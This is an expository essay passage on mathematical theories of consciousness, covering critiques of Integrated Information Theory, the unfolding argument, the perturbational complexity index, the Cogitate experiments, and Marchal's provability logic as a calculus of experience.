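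However we cut this system, the parts affect each other as much as their sizes allow. If the smaller part has $m$ variables, the total is $2m\log_2 p$, and dividing by $m$ gives $2\log_2 p$ for every cut, so all the cuts tie for weakest. With 100 variables, the undivided totals range from $2\log_2 p$ to $100\log_2 p$, and Aaronson found no rule for choosing between them. He avoided the tie by calculating only half of the new values and giving each one to two variables. There is then a single weakest cut, which splits the system in half and keeps each pair of duplicates together, and Φ is $50\log_2 p$. He made the system *less* integrated to get a definite large value, which he took as a sign that the definition was fragile.

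Φ grows in proportion to $n$, so with about $10^{14}$ variables it would exceed any plausible value for a brain. Aaronson argued that each logic gate doesn't have to connect to trillions of others, which real gates can't do. In an expander graph, each gate might have only three wires, yet any group of gates, up to a certain size, connects to a larger group. He was confident that someone could build a sparse network of this kind with a very large Φ. The output can also be fed back in as the next input, which answers the objection that signals pass through only once.

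Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates could be conscious, in a reply that Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. (An XOR gate switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.) Aaronson estimates the grid's Φ at roughly the square root of the number of gates, since cutting a grid of a million gates down the middle severs about a thousand links between neighbours. In a single row of gates, the same cut severs one link, so Φ stays tiny however long the row is.

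Tononi gave several reasons for trusting IIT over our intuitions. Common sense can be wrong, as it was when people believed the Sun orbited the Earth. IIT also explains why the cerebellum seems to add so little to consciousness. And on IIT's account of space, a grid has the right structure for the experience of staring at a blank wall.

Aaronson answered that seeing a wall is different from being one. He also compared IIT to a new thermometer that gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice. Nobody would conclude that boiling water is colder, because boiling water and ice are among the examples from which we learn what "hot" means. He thinks a definition of consciousness must likewise classify people as conscious and simple error-correcting codes as not conscious before we can trust it about fish or coma patients.

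Aaronson also makes an argument about evidence that doesn't depend on intuitions about grids. Tononi treats the cerebellum as a success for IIT because people who lose it are still conscious and can say so. This shows that the cerebellum isn't needed for their experience, but it doesn't rule out a separate experience in the cerebellum that nobody would hear about. Aaronson says that if Tononi may assume the cerebellum has no such experience, his critics may assume the same about a grid.

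That seems right, and it applies to both sides. A grid can't report anything, whereas a person can report what happens when part of their brain stops working. There is also no independent "consciousness-meter" to check a theory against, as Aaronson puts it in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019). The grid therefore doesn't refute IIT. But anyone who accepts that the grid is conscious is relying on the axioms and postulates alone, in the kind of case where Bayne doubts that introspection can guide us.

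Aaronson's figures don't apply to version 4.0, which uses different formulas and separates φs from Φ, so a row of gates with a low φs could now have a high Φ. But simple networks can still have large values. The six-unit network with a Φ of 11,452 was a small lattice, and Albantakis and colleagues report preliminary work suggesting that lattices of specialised units are especially good at producing very large values.

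Adam Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that, according to the theory, a grid with ten times the Φ of your brain has ten times the "amount" of consciousness that you have (the quotation marks are his). We have some idea of what "more conscious" means when someone wakes up, but that doesn't tell us what the grid would have ten times as much of.

### When the definition leaves a choice

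The tie that stopped Aaronson was a gap in the definition, and no amount of computing power would have closed it. Albantakis and colleagues now give rules for several kinds of tie:

- If two causes or effects have the same intrinsic information, the system specifies the one with more integrated information.
- If two partitions tie for weakest, φs is the larger of the two losses.
- If overlapping sets of units tie for the highest φs, so that none of them is uniquely the best, the complex is the next best set that has no equal.

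The rule for partitions gives every finite model a value, but the value can change abruptly. The two units that copy each other perfectly have a φs of 2 only because cutting one connection and cutting both tie, at 1 ibit per connection. Now suppose B copies A correctly only 99 per cent of the time. Cutting the connection from A to B loses

$$0.99 \times \log_2\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.976.$$

Cutting both loses about 1.966, or 0.983 per connection. The single cut is now the weakest, so φs falls from 2 to 0.98. Even an error rate of one in a million would leave φs just under 1. The six-unit ring's φs of 1.74 depends on the same rule, and a small fault in one connection would roughly halve it.

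Φ falls only from 4 to about 3.9 in the copying pair, because it is a sum over distinctions and relations. But φs determines which system is conscious. If an overlapping system had a φs of 1.5, the pair would be the complex if its copying were perfect, but not if one copy in a million went wrong.

The rule for overlapping sets also has an odd consequence. Suppose three identical units are all connected to one another, each pair has a φs of 0.2, and the trio has a φs of 0.1. The three pairs tie and overlap, so the trio becomes the complex, although each pair is more integrated. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that what exists is what exists the most. Without some such rule, however, the theory would not determine which set is the complex in such cases.

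Some ties can't be broken by comparing numbers. Suppose two units, A and B, both switch on when exactly one of them was on a moment ago. If both are on now, the earlier state was either A on and B off, or the reverse. Each of these earlier states has 0.5 ibits of intrinsic information, and swapping the names of the units turns one into the other, so every quantity we could compare must be equal. This tie is fairly harmless because the two resulting structures are mirror images with the same φs and Φ, and a supporter of IIT can say they are one experience described in two ways. A tie between structures that differed in shape would be worse. Exact ties are common in simulations with perfectly reliable units, where many probabilities are exactly 0, ½ or 1, but they would rarely occur among noisy neurons.

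A deeper problem is that real physical systems may not have the kind of description the formulas require. Version 4.0 assumes that a system has a finite number of states, that it changes in discrete steps, and that, given the previous state, each unit's next state is independent of the others'. But a neuron's voltage varies continuously. Aaronson asked whether a model of the brain should record only which neurons are firing, or also their firing rates, internal states and chemical levels. IIT's rule of keeping the scale with the highest φs is meant to settle this, but the search has to start from the smallest units, and there may not be any. If scales could get finer forever, φs might keep rising without reaching a maximum, just as there is no largest number below 1.

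Kleiner and Tull, in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, addressed the problem by working out what the calculation needs. They considered version 3.0, which they say applies only to comparatively simple classical systems. That is a serious limitation if the theory is meant to be fundamental. In their general definition, a physical system needs states, subsystems and ways of being cut. An experience needs an intensity, a distance from other experiences, and some way of scaling its intensity up or down. To find how integrated something is, we calculate the distance between the intact version and each cut version, and take the smallest:

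$$\phi(e) = \min_{z \neq 1} d\bigl(e, e(z)\bigr).$$

Here $e$ is the intact version, $e(z)$ is what remains after cut $z$, and 1 stands for no cut. The conscious part is the subsystem where this number is highest.

Kleiner and Tull show that version 3.0 and a quantum version by Paolo Zanardi and colleagues are special cases of their general definition, so the general method doesn't depend on units that are either on or off. But the definition works for many choices of systems, cuts and distances, and each choice produces its own integrated information theory. Kleiner and Tull say they neither justify nor criticise these structures as models of consciousness. They also had to decide what happens when no subsystem has the highest value, and chose to make the conscious part empty. Anyone extending version 4.0 to continuous systems would face similar decisions, which the axioms don't obviously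 settle.

### What can be calculated

Even if all the definitions were settled, researchers studying a system of $n$ units would still have to examine $2^n - 1$ sets of units, consider the ways of dividing each set, and test every pairing of a set with the units that might be its cause or effect. The table shows how fast these numbers grow, counting only divisions of the whole system and ignoring the directions in which connections can be cut.

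| Units | Sets of units | Ways to divide the whole | Pairings to test | Largest possible number of relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 49 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | 225 | 32,767 |
| 6 | 63 | 202 | 3,969 | about $10^{19}$ |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,974 | about 1 million | about $10^{308}$ |
| 20 | about 1 million | about $5 \times 10^{13}$ | about $10^{12}$ | about $10^{315{,}652}$ |

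A computer that tested a billion divisions a second would take about 14 hours to test all the divisions of 20 units and about 27 million years to test those of 30.

Some proven results reduce the computation needed. Even in a huge network, a computer can quickly check whether signals can travel from every unit to every other, and if they can't, φs is zero. Albantakis and colleagues also cite a proof that the ibits lost to a partition can't exceed the number of possible connections it cuts, but this limit can be far above the actual loss. Splitting the six-unit ring into two halves cuts 18 possible connections but loses only 1.74 ibits.

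Stopping the search early can make the estimate of φs too high or too low. It would be too high if an untried partition did less damage. It can also be too low, because φs is the loss at the partition that is weakest *for its size*, which may not be the partition with the smallest loss. For example, trying only a one-way cut on the perfect copying pair would give 1, when the right answer is 2.

A cleverer method might avoid most of the search. But Aaronson conjectured that even approximating the older Φ is NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. He didn't prove this, and a proof for the older Φ wouldn't automatically apply to version 4.0. Even if Φ can't be calculated in practice, a system can still have it, just as the digit in the $10^{100}$th decimal place of π is either even or odd, although we may never find out which.

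If the brain has a correct description in finite, discrete terms, its Φ could have a definite value that is just hard to compute. Better algorithms would bring us closer to it, and meanwhile researchers could compare small models and look for patterns that hold as the models grow. If the brain has no such description, or has several that are equally good, faster computers won't help. Researchers would first have to decide which description to use, and two who chose differently could both calculate Φ correctly and still disagree about how conscious the same brain is.

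## Can a theory that assigns experiences be tested?

Researchers test a theory of experience by recording someone's brain, working out what the theory implies about their experience, and comparing that with what the person reports. They rely on reports because nobody can inspect an experience directly. Integrated information theory is hard to test this way because it implies that grids of logic gates have experiences and that some machines that would talk exactly as we do have none. Its critics argue that no report could ever count against it.

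### Comparing a prediction with a report

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe the usual experiment with two functions. Suppose researchers show a picture of a cat to one of a person's eyes and a picture of a house to the other. The person sees one picture for a few seconds, then the other, and presses a button to show which. The resulting dataset $o$ contains brain recordings and button presses. From the recordings, the theory predicts a set of experiences that the person might be having, $pred(o)$. From the button presses, the experimenter infers one experience, $inf(o)$. There is a mismatch if

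$$inf(o) \notin pred(o).$$

If the experience a theory predicts doesn't match the one researchers infer from a person's button press, either the theory is wrong or the inference is, perhaps because the person pressed the wrong button. In "no-report" experiments, researchers instead infer experience from an involuntary sign alone, such as a pattern of eye movements, after first checking that it matches what people say they see. With animals, they infer it from behaviour.

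On this account, Aaronson's conscious grid doesn't test IIT, because there is nothing to compare the theory's prediction with. Hoel later accepted in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that such a case could count against a theory, provided critics state explicitly that they take the grid's simple behaviour as evidence that it isn't highly conscious.

### The unfolding argument

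The two units that copy each other have a φs of 2. We can imitate them with a row of pairs, in which each unit copies the opposite unit in the previous pair. After three steps, the fourth pair is in the state the original pair would have reached. But signals in the row only travel forwards, so its φs is zero. This "unfolds" the loop into a chain, which needs an extra pair of units for every step.

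Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, apply this to all theories that identify consciousness with a particular pattern of causes, including IIT and recurrent processing theory, according to which vision becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports.
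2. For any system with feedback, some feed-forward system has the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't take internal workings as a sign of consciousness at the outset, because they are trying to find out how the two are connected.

IIT is false if the feed-forward copy is conscious, and Doerig and colleagues say that defenders of IIT have no evidence, other than the theory itself, that the copy is not conscious.

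Doerig and colleagues illustrate this with an implant. A surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still says that the rain sounds lovely. According to IIT, the patient's experience of sound may have changed completely.

An engineer could also give a feed-forward network as much Φ as they liked without changing its answers. Aaronson's polynomial system has an enormous Φ on the older definition, and its calculation is reversible, so the engineer could insert it into the network and add a later stage that undoes its effect. Doerig and colleagues describe a machine that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

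They think functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument, because these theories identify consciousness with what a system does, not with how its parts are connected. The best known is global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. A feed-forward network can broadcast too, so unfolding doesn't change what the theory predicts.

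### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel think the problem is much more general. Their first theorem assumes that a theory is minimally informative, meaning that for any prediction it makes, other data would lead to a prediction that shares no experience with the first. It also assumes that predictions and inferences rest on independent data, meaning that a system's internal workings could differ in any way while its reports stayed the same.

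If someone reports seeing a cat, then by the second assumption there could be another system that gives the same report but works differently inside. We can choose its internal workings so that the theory's predictions for the two systems have no experience in common. The experimenter infers a cat in both cases, but at most one prediction can include a cat, so at least one doesn't match the inference. The same reasoning applies to every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

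A theorist could try to avoid this by tying the two kinds of data together. Suppose the theory is that people are conscious of whatever they can report. The prediction then follows from the report, so no button press could contradict it. Kleiner and Hoel call this strict dependence. They prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify, because researchers could use the list of possible reports to work out whether it passes, without running the experiment. They say this arguably applies to some versions of global workspace theory.

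In ordinary sciences, researchers can separately measure the two things a theory connects. For example, physicists can test whether temperature depends on the motion of molecules by measuring the motion one way and the temperature another, with a thermometer that responds to temperature itself. In consciousness research, however, the standard assumption is that the physical system fixes both the brain recording and the report, so the experience makes no separate contribution to the data.

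Kleiner and Hoel see two possible solutions. One is to find a partial dependence between prediction and report, strong enough to block arbitrary substitutions but weak enough to allow a mismatch, though they knew of no theory that had this. The other is for a theory to imply that experience affects the brain in ways physics alone would not predict, so that researchers could look for those effects. Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, traces the whole problem to the habit of taking neuroscience's account of the brain as complete and then adding a theory of consciousness to it.

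### Can the theories be rescued?

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalist theories, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different wiring can. Adding 7 to a number and then subtracting it changes a program's algorithm but not its answers. A machine could even pass for a person by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, without doing any of the thinking. If reports are the only evidence, no experiment can show that people have a global workspace rather than a lookup table.

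Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that if we define the workspace by its function, the table has one too. Usher and colleagues think this abandons functionalism for behaviourism, since the table and the workspace share only their inputs and outputs. That seems right, so functionalists can use the unfolding argument against IIT only by giving up claims about how the mind works inside.

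Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories allows no substitutions. Such a theory must still allow a report to contradict it, or Kleiner and Hoel's second theorem will rule it out. Hoel's later paper makes it harder to meet both conditions. For any task that a computer can perform, there is a shortest program that performs it. If a theory treats that program differently from the one actually running, we can substitute one for the other. If it never does, only the inputs and outputs matter to the theory.

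Usher and colleagues propose testing theories on people first. We trust a person's report partly because their brain resembles ours, and we know from our own experience what it is like to have such a brain. A feed-forward robot lacks that resemblance, so its reports are weaker evidence. They also reject the fourth premise. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in part of a volunteer's brain and ask whether the experience changed. The experiment doesn't require assuming that feedback matters, and the volunteer could report a change or no change.

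Kleiner and Hoel considered restricting the evidence to humans but rejected the idea, because if an animal behaved as though it were in agony and a theory implied that it felt nothing, we would have to believe the theory. They also suspect that substitutions exist within human brains, especially once experimenters interfere with them. But we can trust human reports *more* without completely ignoring how animals behave. Experiments on people could then support or undermine a theory, though the support would weaken as the theory is applied to brains less like ours, and would be very weak for a grid.

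*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) argues that if IIT is true, reports about experience can be completely unrelated to the experience itself, so we can't trust the reports that IIT's axioms come from. A defender can answer that reports might be reliable in humans and unreliable in unfolded machines. But an unfolded copy of Tononi would write down the same five axioms and find them equally impossible to doubt.

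Other replies concern the copy itself. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources", and that the copy tends to stop matching the original when someone interferes with it. The objection about size is weak, because Doerig and colleagues need only a pair of small robots, but the one about interference is stronger. They count an electrode as another input, but a copy has to match only for the inputs its builder planned for, and brain experiments often damage or stimulate parts that the copy doesn't have. *Time consciousness* objects that the argument depends on dividing time into discrete moments, with an input at one and an output at another.

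Hoel applies the dilemma to large language models. A deployed model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, so in principle a simple feed-forward network or a lookup table could replace it. Hoel argues that any theory that counts the model as conscious is either trivial or false, and concludes that such models are not conscious. Human brains keep learning, and Hoel thinks a theory based on continual learning can avoid both problems. His conclusion about language models also assumes that every conscious system falls under some testable theory. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that we could never confirm the model's consciousness scientifically.

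### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors face a practical version of the problem. Some patients open their eyes after a coma but show no sign of awareness, and a few of them may be conscious but unable to respond. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, proposed a measure for such patients, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They calculated it as follows:

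1. A magnetic coil held against the head activates a patch of cortex, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) with 60 electrodes records the brain's response for about 300 milliseconds. They average the response over many pulses.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It fills in a table of places and times, with a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
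3. A compression algorithm reads through the table and counts the new patterns it meets. For example, it splits 0101010101010101 into three pieces (0, 1 and a long repeat), but 0001101001000101 into six.
4. They adjust this count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s in it.

If $c$ is the number of patterns, $L$ the number of cells and $H$ the entropy of the 0s and 1s (highest when there are equal numbers of each), then

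$$\mathrm{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}.$$

A large table filled at random would score about 1. One healthy volunteer scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex, but so uniformly that the PCI was still only 0.23. A high score therefore requires a response that is widespread and varied.

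Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions with 52 people:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol (6 people) | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia or deep sedation (three drugs) | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |

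Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. The two in the study could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, and their scores were as high as those of healthy people.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues then tested the index on a larger scale in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016). They first measured it in 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. Thirty-six of 38 minimally conscious patients scored above the same cut-off, as did nine of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state.

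A later and smaller study, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found a detection rate of 92 per cent. Patients capable of more complex behaviour didn't have significantly higher scores, which suggests that PCI doesn't just measure what patients can do. The expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* notes that the original calculation needs at least 60 electrodes and complicated statistics, which few ordinary hospitals can manage. A faster version, PCI-ST, works with fewer electrodes and had a detection rate of 91.9 per cent. Some studies suggest that it can also help predict which patients will recover.

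The nine patients above the cut-off may have been conscious with no way to show it, or the index may have misclassified them. Researchers can't ask them, so the case for hidden consciousness depends on how well the cut-off worked in people who could answer. Usher and colleagues recommend this kind of inference, and it is much stronger for an injured human brain than it would be for an octopus or a computer.

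IIT's idea that consciousness requires both integration and differentiation inspired PCI, but PCI does not measure Φ. Calculating PCI involves no transition probability matrix, no search for the weakest partition and no list of distinctions and relations. PCI could even be high in a system whose φs is zero because it has no feedback. If a pulse travelled one way through a long chain of areas that each responded differently, the response would be widespread and hard to compress. Doerig and colleagues think such measures work because awake human brains need feedback to process information efficiently in a small skull. If they are right, PCI's success is compatible with many theories. PCI also doesn't provide a ratio scale, so a score of 0.6 does not mean twice as much consciousness as 0.3.

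### The Cogitate experiments

Another approach is adversarial collaboration. Supporters of competing theories write down conflicting predictions and agree in advance on what would count against each theory, and researchers committed to neither collect the data. The Cogitate Consortium did this for IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, the brain-based version of the workspace idea, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

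The consortium tested 256 people with three methods: brain scans that track blood flow, recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes already implanted in patients with epilepsy. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. All the images were easy to see. Most were irrelevant to the task, so the brain activity they caused was less likely to reflect a decision or a button press.

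| | IIT | Global neuronal workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what someone sees | Back of the cortex: **found** | Prefrontal cortex too: **partly found**. It carried the category of a picture, but not details such as which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays | Activity lasts as long as the picture: **found** | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears: second burst **mostly missing** |
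| How areas communicate | Lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex: **not found** | Brief synchrony between prefrontal and visual areas: **partly found** |

Each theory failed on something its supporters had agreed was important. The missing synchrony is a problem for IIT because the theory makes consciousness depend on how brain areas affect one another, not just on which areas are active. The missing second burst is a problem for workspace theorists because people saw the picture disappear.

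But IIT's predictions came from the further assumption that the back of the cortex has the highest φs, not from a calculation. A supporter can give up that assumption and keep the axioms, the formulas and the identity between experience and structure. Workspace theorists can similarly revise their view of when the brain broadcasts. The experiment therefore tested each theory's account of the human brain fairly well, but barely tested IIT's claims about grids or computers.

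A later collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with theories of predictive processing. It planned to test a more central claim of IIT, that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they are able to fire. This prediction is distinctive but difficult to test through people's reports. If a neuron would have stayed silent anyway, the rest of the brain receives the same signals whether or not it could have fired, so it is hard to see how the person could notice a difference and mention it.

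### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, a few months after Cogitate announced its first results, 124 researchers published an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading and well-tested theory when, in their view, the experiments had not tested its central claims. They also worried about the theory's implications for debates over coma patients, fetuses and laboratory-grown brain tissue. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* recounts that critics found it especially implausible that a grid of logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing. David Chalmers, who doesn't endorse IIT, thought the label was grossly disproportionate to the theory's faults.

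The dispute continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. A large group of critics argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues answered in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the critics were defending a rival paradigm that explains what brains do but leaves out experience. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued in the same journal that neither kind of accusation was helping the field.

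The complaint about news coverage is partly justified, since evidence about the back of the cortex only weakly supports the claim that experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. A theory can be wildly implausible and still scientific, so what IIT implies about the grid doesn't make it unscientific. Untestability is the serious objection, but if Kleiner and Hoel are right, it applies to nearly every current theory, so it isn't a reason to single out IIT.

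### Is there one level of consciousness?

In *Are there levels of consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue against the idea that consciousness comes in levels, from coma up to full wakefulness. PCI and Φ both imply such levels, because each is a single number. Some states restrict what a person can experience, and others restrict what they can do with an experience, such as remember it, reason about it or act on it. A vivid dream may be full of detail but leave the dreamer unable to reason properly. A sedated patient may follow simple instructions but take in little of the room. Bayne and colleagues see no reason why one of these states must be higher than the other.

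In Casali and colleagues' results, lightly sedated volunteers had an average PCI of 0.39, and one person who was just falling asleep had the same score. That person scored 0.46 during a dream, which is within the range for healthy people who are awake. These scores may be good evidence that some experience was present, but the matching scores of 0.39 don't show that falling asleep and light sedation involve the same amount of it.

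Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton extended this idea to other species in *Dimensions of animal consciousness* (2020). They propose a profile with five dimensions:

- how finely the animal perceives things, which can differ between its senses;
- how rich its good and bad feelings are;
- how unified its experience is at one time;
- how far its experience connects the past, present and future;
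- how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

An octopus might have rich perception but less unity, because much of its nervous system is in its arms. A jay that hides food and returns for it later might experience a strong connection between past and future. Birch and colleagues don't add up the dimensions, unlike welfare researchers, who use animals' traits as evidence of how much the animals can suffer.

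Without weights, we can rank two profiles only if one is at least as high as the other on every dimension. Suppose an octopus scores 8 for perception and 3 for unity, and a jay scores 5 for both. With equal weights, the octopus totals 11 and the jay 10. If unity counts double, the jay totals 15 and the octopus 14. We could not determine which weights to use by measuring either animal better, and we could add the scores only if their units were comparable.

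A supporter of IIT could reply that these dimensions describe the quality of an experience, while Φ measures its quantity. This view is consistent and would rank any two experiences. But if a dream and a sedated state had the same Φ, or one had twice as much as the other, nobody could confirm that comparison by having both experiences.

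## Can logic serve as a calculus of experience?

A logician can study experience without recording anyone's brain, by writing rules for statements such as "she knows it is raining" or "he believes that she knows" and deriving what follows. When Bruno Marchal told the Everything List that there was a calculus of experience, he meant logics of this kind, which produce no quantities. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, AI researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, have also used logic to calculate numbers, but those numbers don't measure feelings.

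### A machine that proves things about itself

Marchal's *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004) assumes that, at some level of detail, a doctor could replace your brain with a digital one without changing your experience. Supporters of IIT would reject this, because in their theory experience depends on the hardware. Marchal works out what follows from the assumption without arguing for it.

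If a brain can be digital, engineers could copy it. Suppose they scan you in Brussels, destroy the original, and rebuild you in both Washington and Moscow. An observer sees one person become two, but each copy records only one city in their diary, and before the scan you could not have predicted which city you would record. Marchal looks to the mathematics of proof for a formal version of this difference between the outside and inside views.

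The machine he has in mind is a computer program that lists theorems of arithmetic. We assume that it is sound, so that everything it proves is true. Write $Bp$ for "the machine proves $p$". Marchal reads $B$ as "believes", but by this he means only that the machine asserts $p$ sooner or later. Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so $Bp$ is itself a statement of arithmetic, namely that some number codes a proof of $p$. The machine can therefore prove things about its own proofs, and it follows three rules:

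- If it proves $p$, it also proves $Bp$.
- It proves $B(p \to q) \to (Bp \to Bq)$, so it can prove that it draws the obvious conclusions.
- It proves $Bp \to BBp$.

If $B$ stood for knowledge, we would expect $Bp \to p$ as well, since nobody can know something false. That formula is true of our machine for every $p$ because we assumed the machine is sound, but the machine cannot prove it for every $p$.

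### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb showed that such a machine proves $Bp \to p$ only if it also proves $p$. Marchal explains why with a story adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan. An anxious student trusts his teacher, who has told him that if he ever believes he will pass his exams, he will pass. But he doesn't believe he will pass. He visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a priestess there tells him, "If you ever believe I am a knight, you will pass."

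He has no reason at first to think she is a knight, so he considers what would happen if he did. He would believe what she said, and he would also be aware of believing she was a knight, so he would believe he was going to pass. By the teacher's promise, he would then pass. The priestess said exactly this, that he would pass if he believed she was a knight, so she told the truth and must be a knight. Now he believes she is a knight, and so he believes he will pass.

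Arithmetic doesn't need the priestess. For any sentence $p$, Gödel's methods produce a sentence $k$ that the machine can prove equivalent to $Bk \to p$. Suppose the machine also proves $Bp \to p$. Then it can reason as follows:

1. $k$ implies $Bk \to p$. By the first two rules, $Bk$ implies $B(Bk \to p)$, and therefore $BBk \to Bp$.
2. By the third rule, $Bk$ implies $BBk$. So $Bk$ implies $Bp$.
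3. Since $Bp$ implies $p$, $Bk$ implies $p$.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to $k$, so the machine has proved $k$. By the first rule it also proves $Bk$.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $p$.

Let $p$ be "0 = 1". If the machine could prove "if this machine proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent machine therefore can't prove $Bp \to p$ for every $p$. It can't even prove that it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

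This is why Marchal treats provability as a kind of belief. A person can hold a belief without being able to rule out that it is false. Likewise, our machine can't prove in general that what it proves is true, even though it never proves anything false.

In 1976 Robert Solovay worked out the complete logic of this situation. A system that Marchal calls G contains exactly the general principles that the machine can prove about its own provability. A larger system, G*, contains all the true ones, including $Bp \to p$ and the statement that the machine is consistent. A computer can decide whether any given formula belongs to each system. Marchal looks for qualia in the gap between them, which consists of truths about the machine that the machine can't prove.

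### From proving to knowing

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, one proposed definition of knowledge is true belief. Socrates rejects it, and most philosophers since have agreed with him, because a lucky guess can be true. A belief that comes with a proof isn't a lucky guess, so the definition is more reasonable for Marchal's machine. He defines knowing as

$$Cp = Bp \wedge p,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and".

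Two principles of knowledge now follow. The first is $Cp \to p$, which holds because $Cp$ is defined as $Bp \wedge p$. The second is $Cp \to CCp$, which means that whatever the machine knows, it knows that it knows. If $Cp$ holds, then so do $Bp$ and $p$, and the third rule gives $BBp$. The machine can prove the conjunction of any two statements it proves, so $BBp$ and $Bp$ give $B(Bp \wedge p)$, which is $B(Cp)$. Together, $B(Cp)$ and $Cp$ are $CCp$.

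The machine can prove both principles about itself. Several logicians independently showed that the complete logic of $C$ is a known system called S4Grz. S4 is a standard logic of knowledge built on the two principles above. "Grz" stands for Andrzej Grzegorczyk and adds the axiom

$$C(C(p \to Cp) \to p) \to p.$$

In models of how knowledge develops, this formula means that if one state of knowledge can lead to a different one, the second can never lead back to the first. Marchal compares this to a subjective time that runs in only one direction.

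Because the machine is sound, it knows exactly the sentences it proves. $B$ and $C$ still have different logics, because the machine can't prove that they always coincide. Marchal also shows that no single formula of arithmetic can define "known by this machine" for all sentences, since such a formula would lead to a version of the liar paradox. He suggests that this is why people resist identifying themselves with any machine described to them.

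### Where Marchal puts qualia

Marchal has two more definitions, both of which add consistency. He needs it because certainty requires at least one continuation. After the scan in Brussels, you can't be certain of seeing Moscow. But if coffee is waiting in both cities, you can be certain of getting some, as long as the engineers rebuild you in at least one of them. If they never rebuild you, "every copy gets coffee" is true only because there are no copies, and "no copy gets coffee" is true for the same reason.

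Consistency plays the same role for the machine. $\neg B\neg p$ means that the machine doesn't prove that $p$ is false, so adding $p$ to what it has proved would not cause a contradiction. The four notions are:

| Symbol | Definition | Marchal's reading | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Bp$ | The machine proves $p$ | Believing | The machine can't prove $Bp \to p$ in general |
| $Cp$ | $Bp \wedge p$ | Knowing | $Cp \to p$ and $Cp \to CCp$ |
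| $Pp$ | $Bp \wedge \neg B\neg p$ | Betting | $Pp \to \neg P\neg p$ |
| $Op$ | $Bp \wedge \neg B\neg p \wedge p$ | Betting correctly | $Op \to p$ and $Op \to \neg O\neg p$ |

Under the principle in the third row, someone certain of $p$ isn't also certain of its opposite. The machine can't prove this for $B$, since that would mean proving its own consistency. G* does contain the principle for $B$, because it contains both $Bp \to p$ and $p \to \neg B\neg p$, which together imply it. Marchal writes that G* lacks it too, but this is a slip.

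Marchal links the notions that include consistency to immediate experience, and one of their properties suits this reading. $PPp$ would require the machine to prove $Pp$, and so to prove that it is consistent, which it can't do. $PPp$ is therefore false whenever $Pp$ is true. With $C$ the machine can always know that it knows, but $P$ doesn't allow this kind of reflection. We might compare this to the difference between reflecting that one is in pain and being absorbed in the pain.

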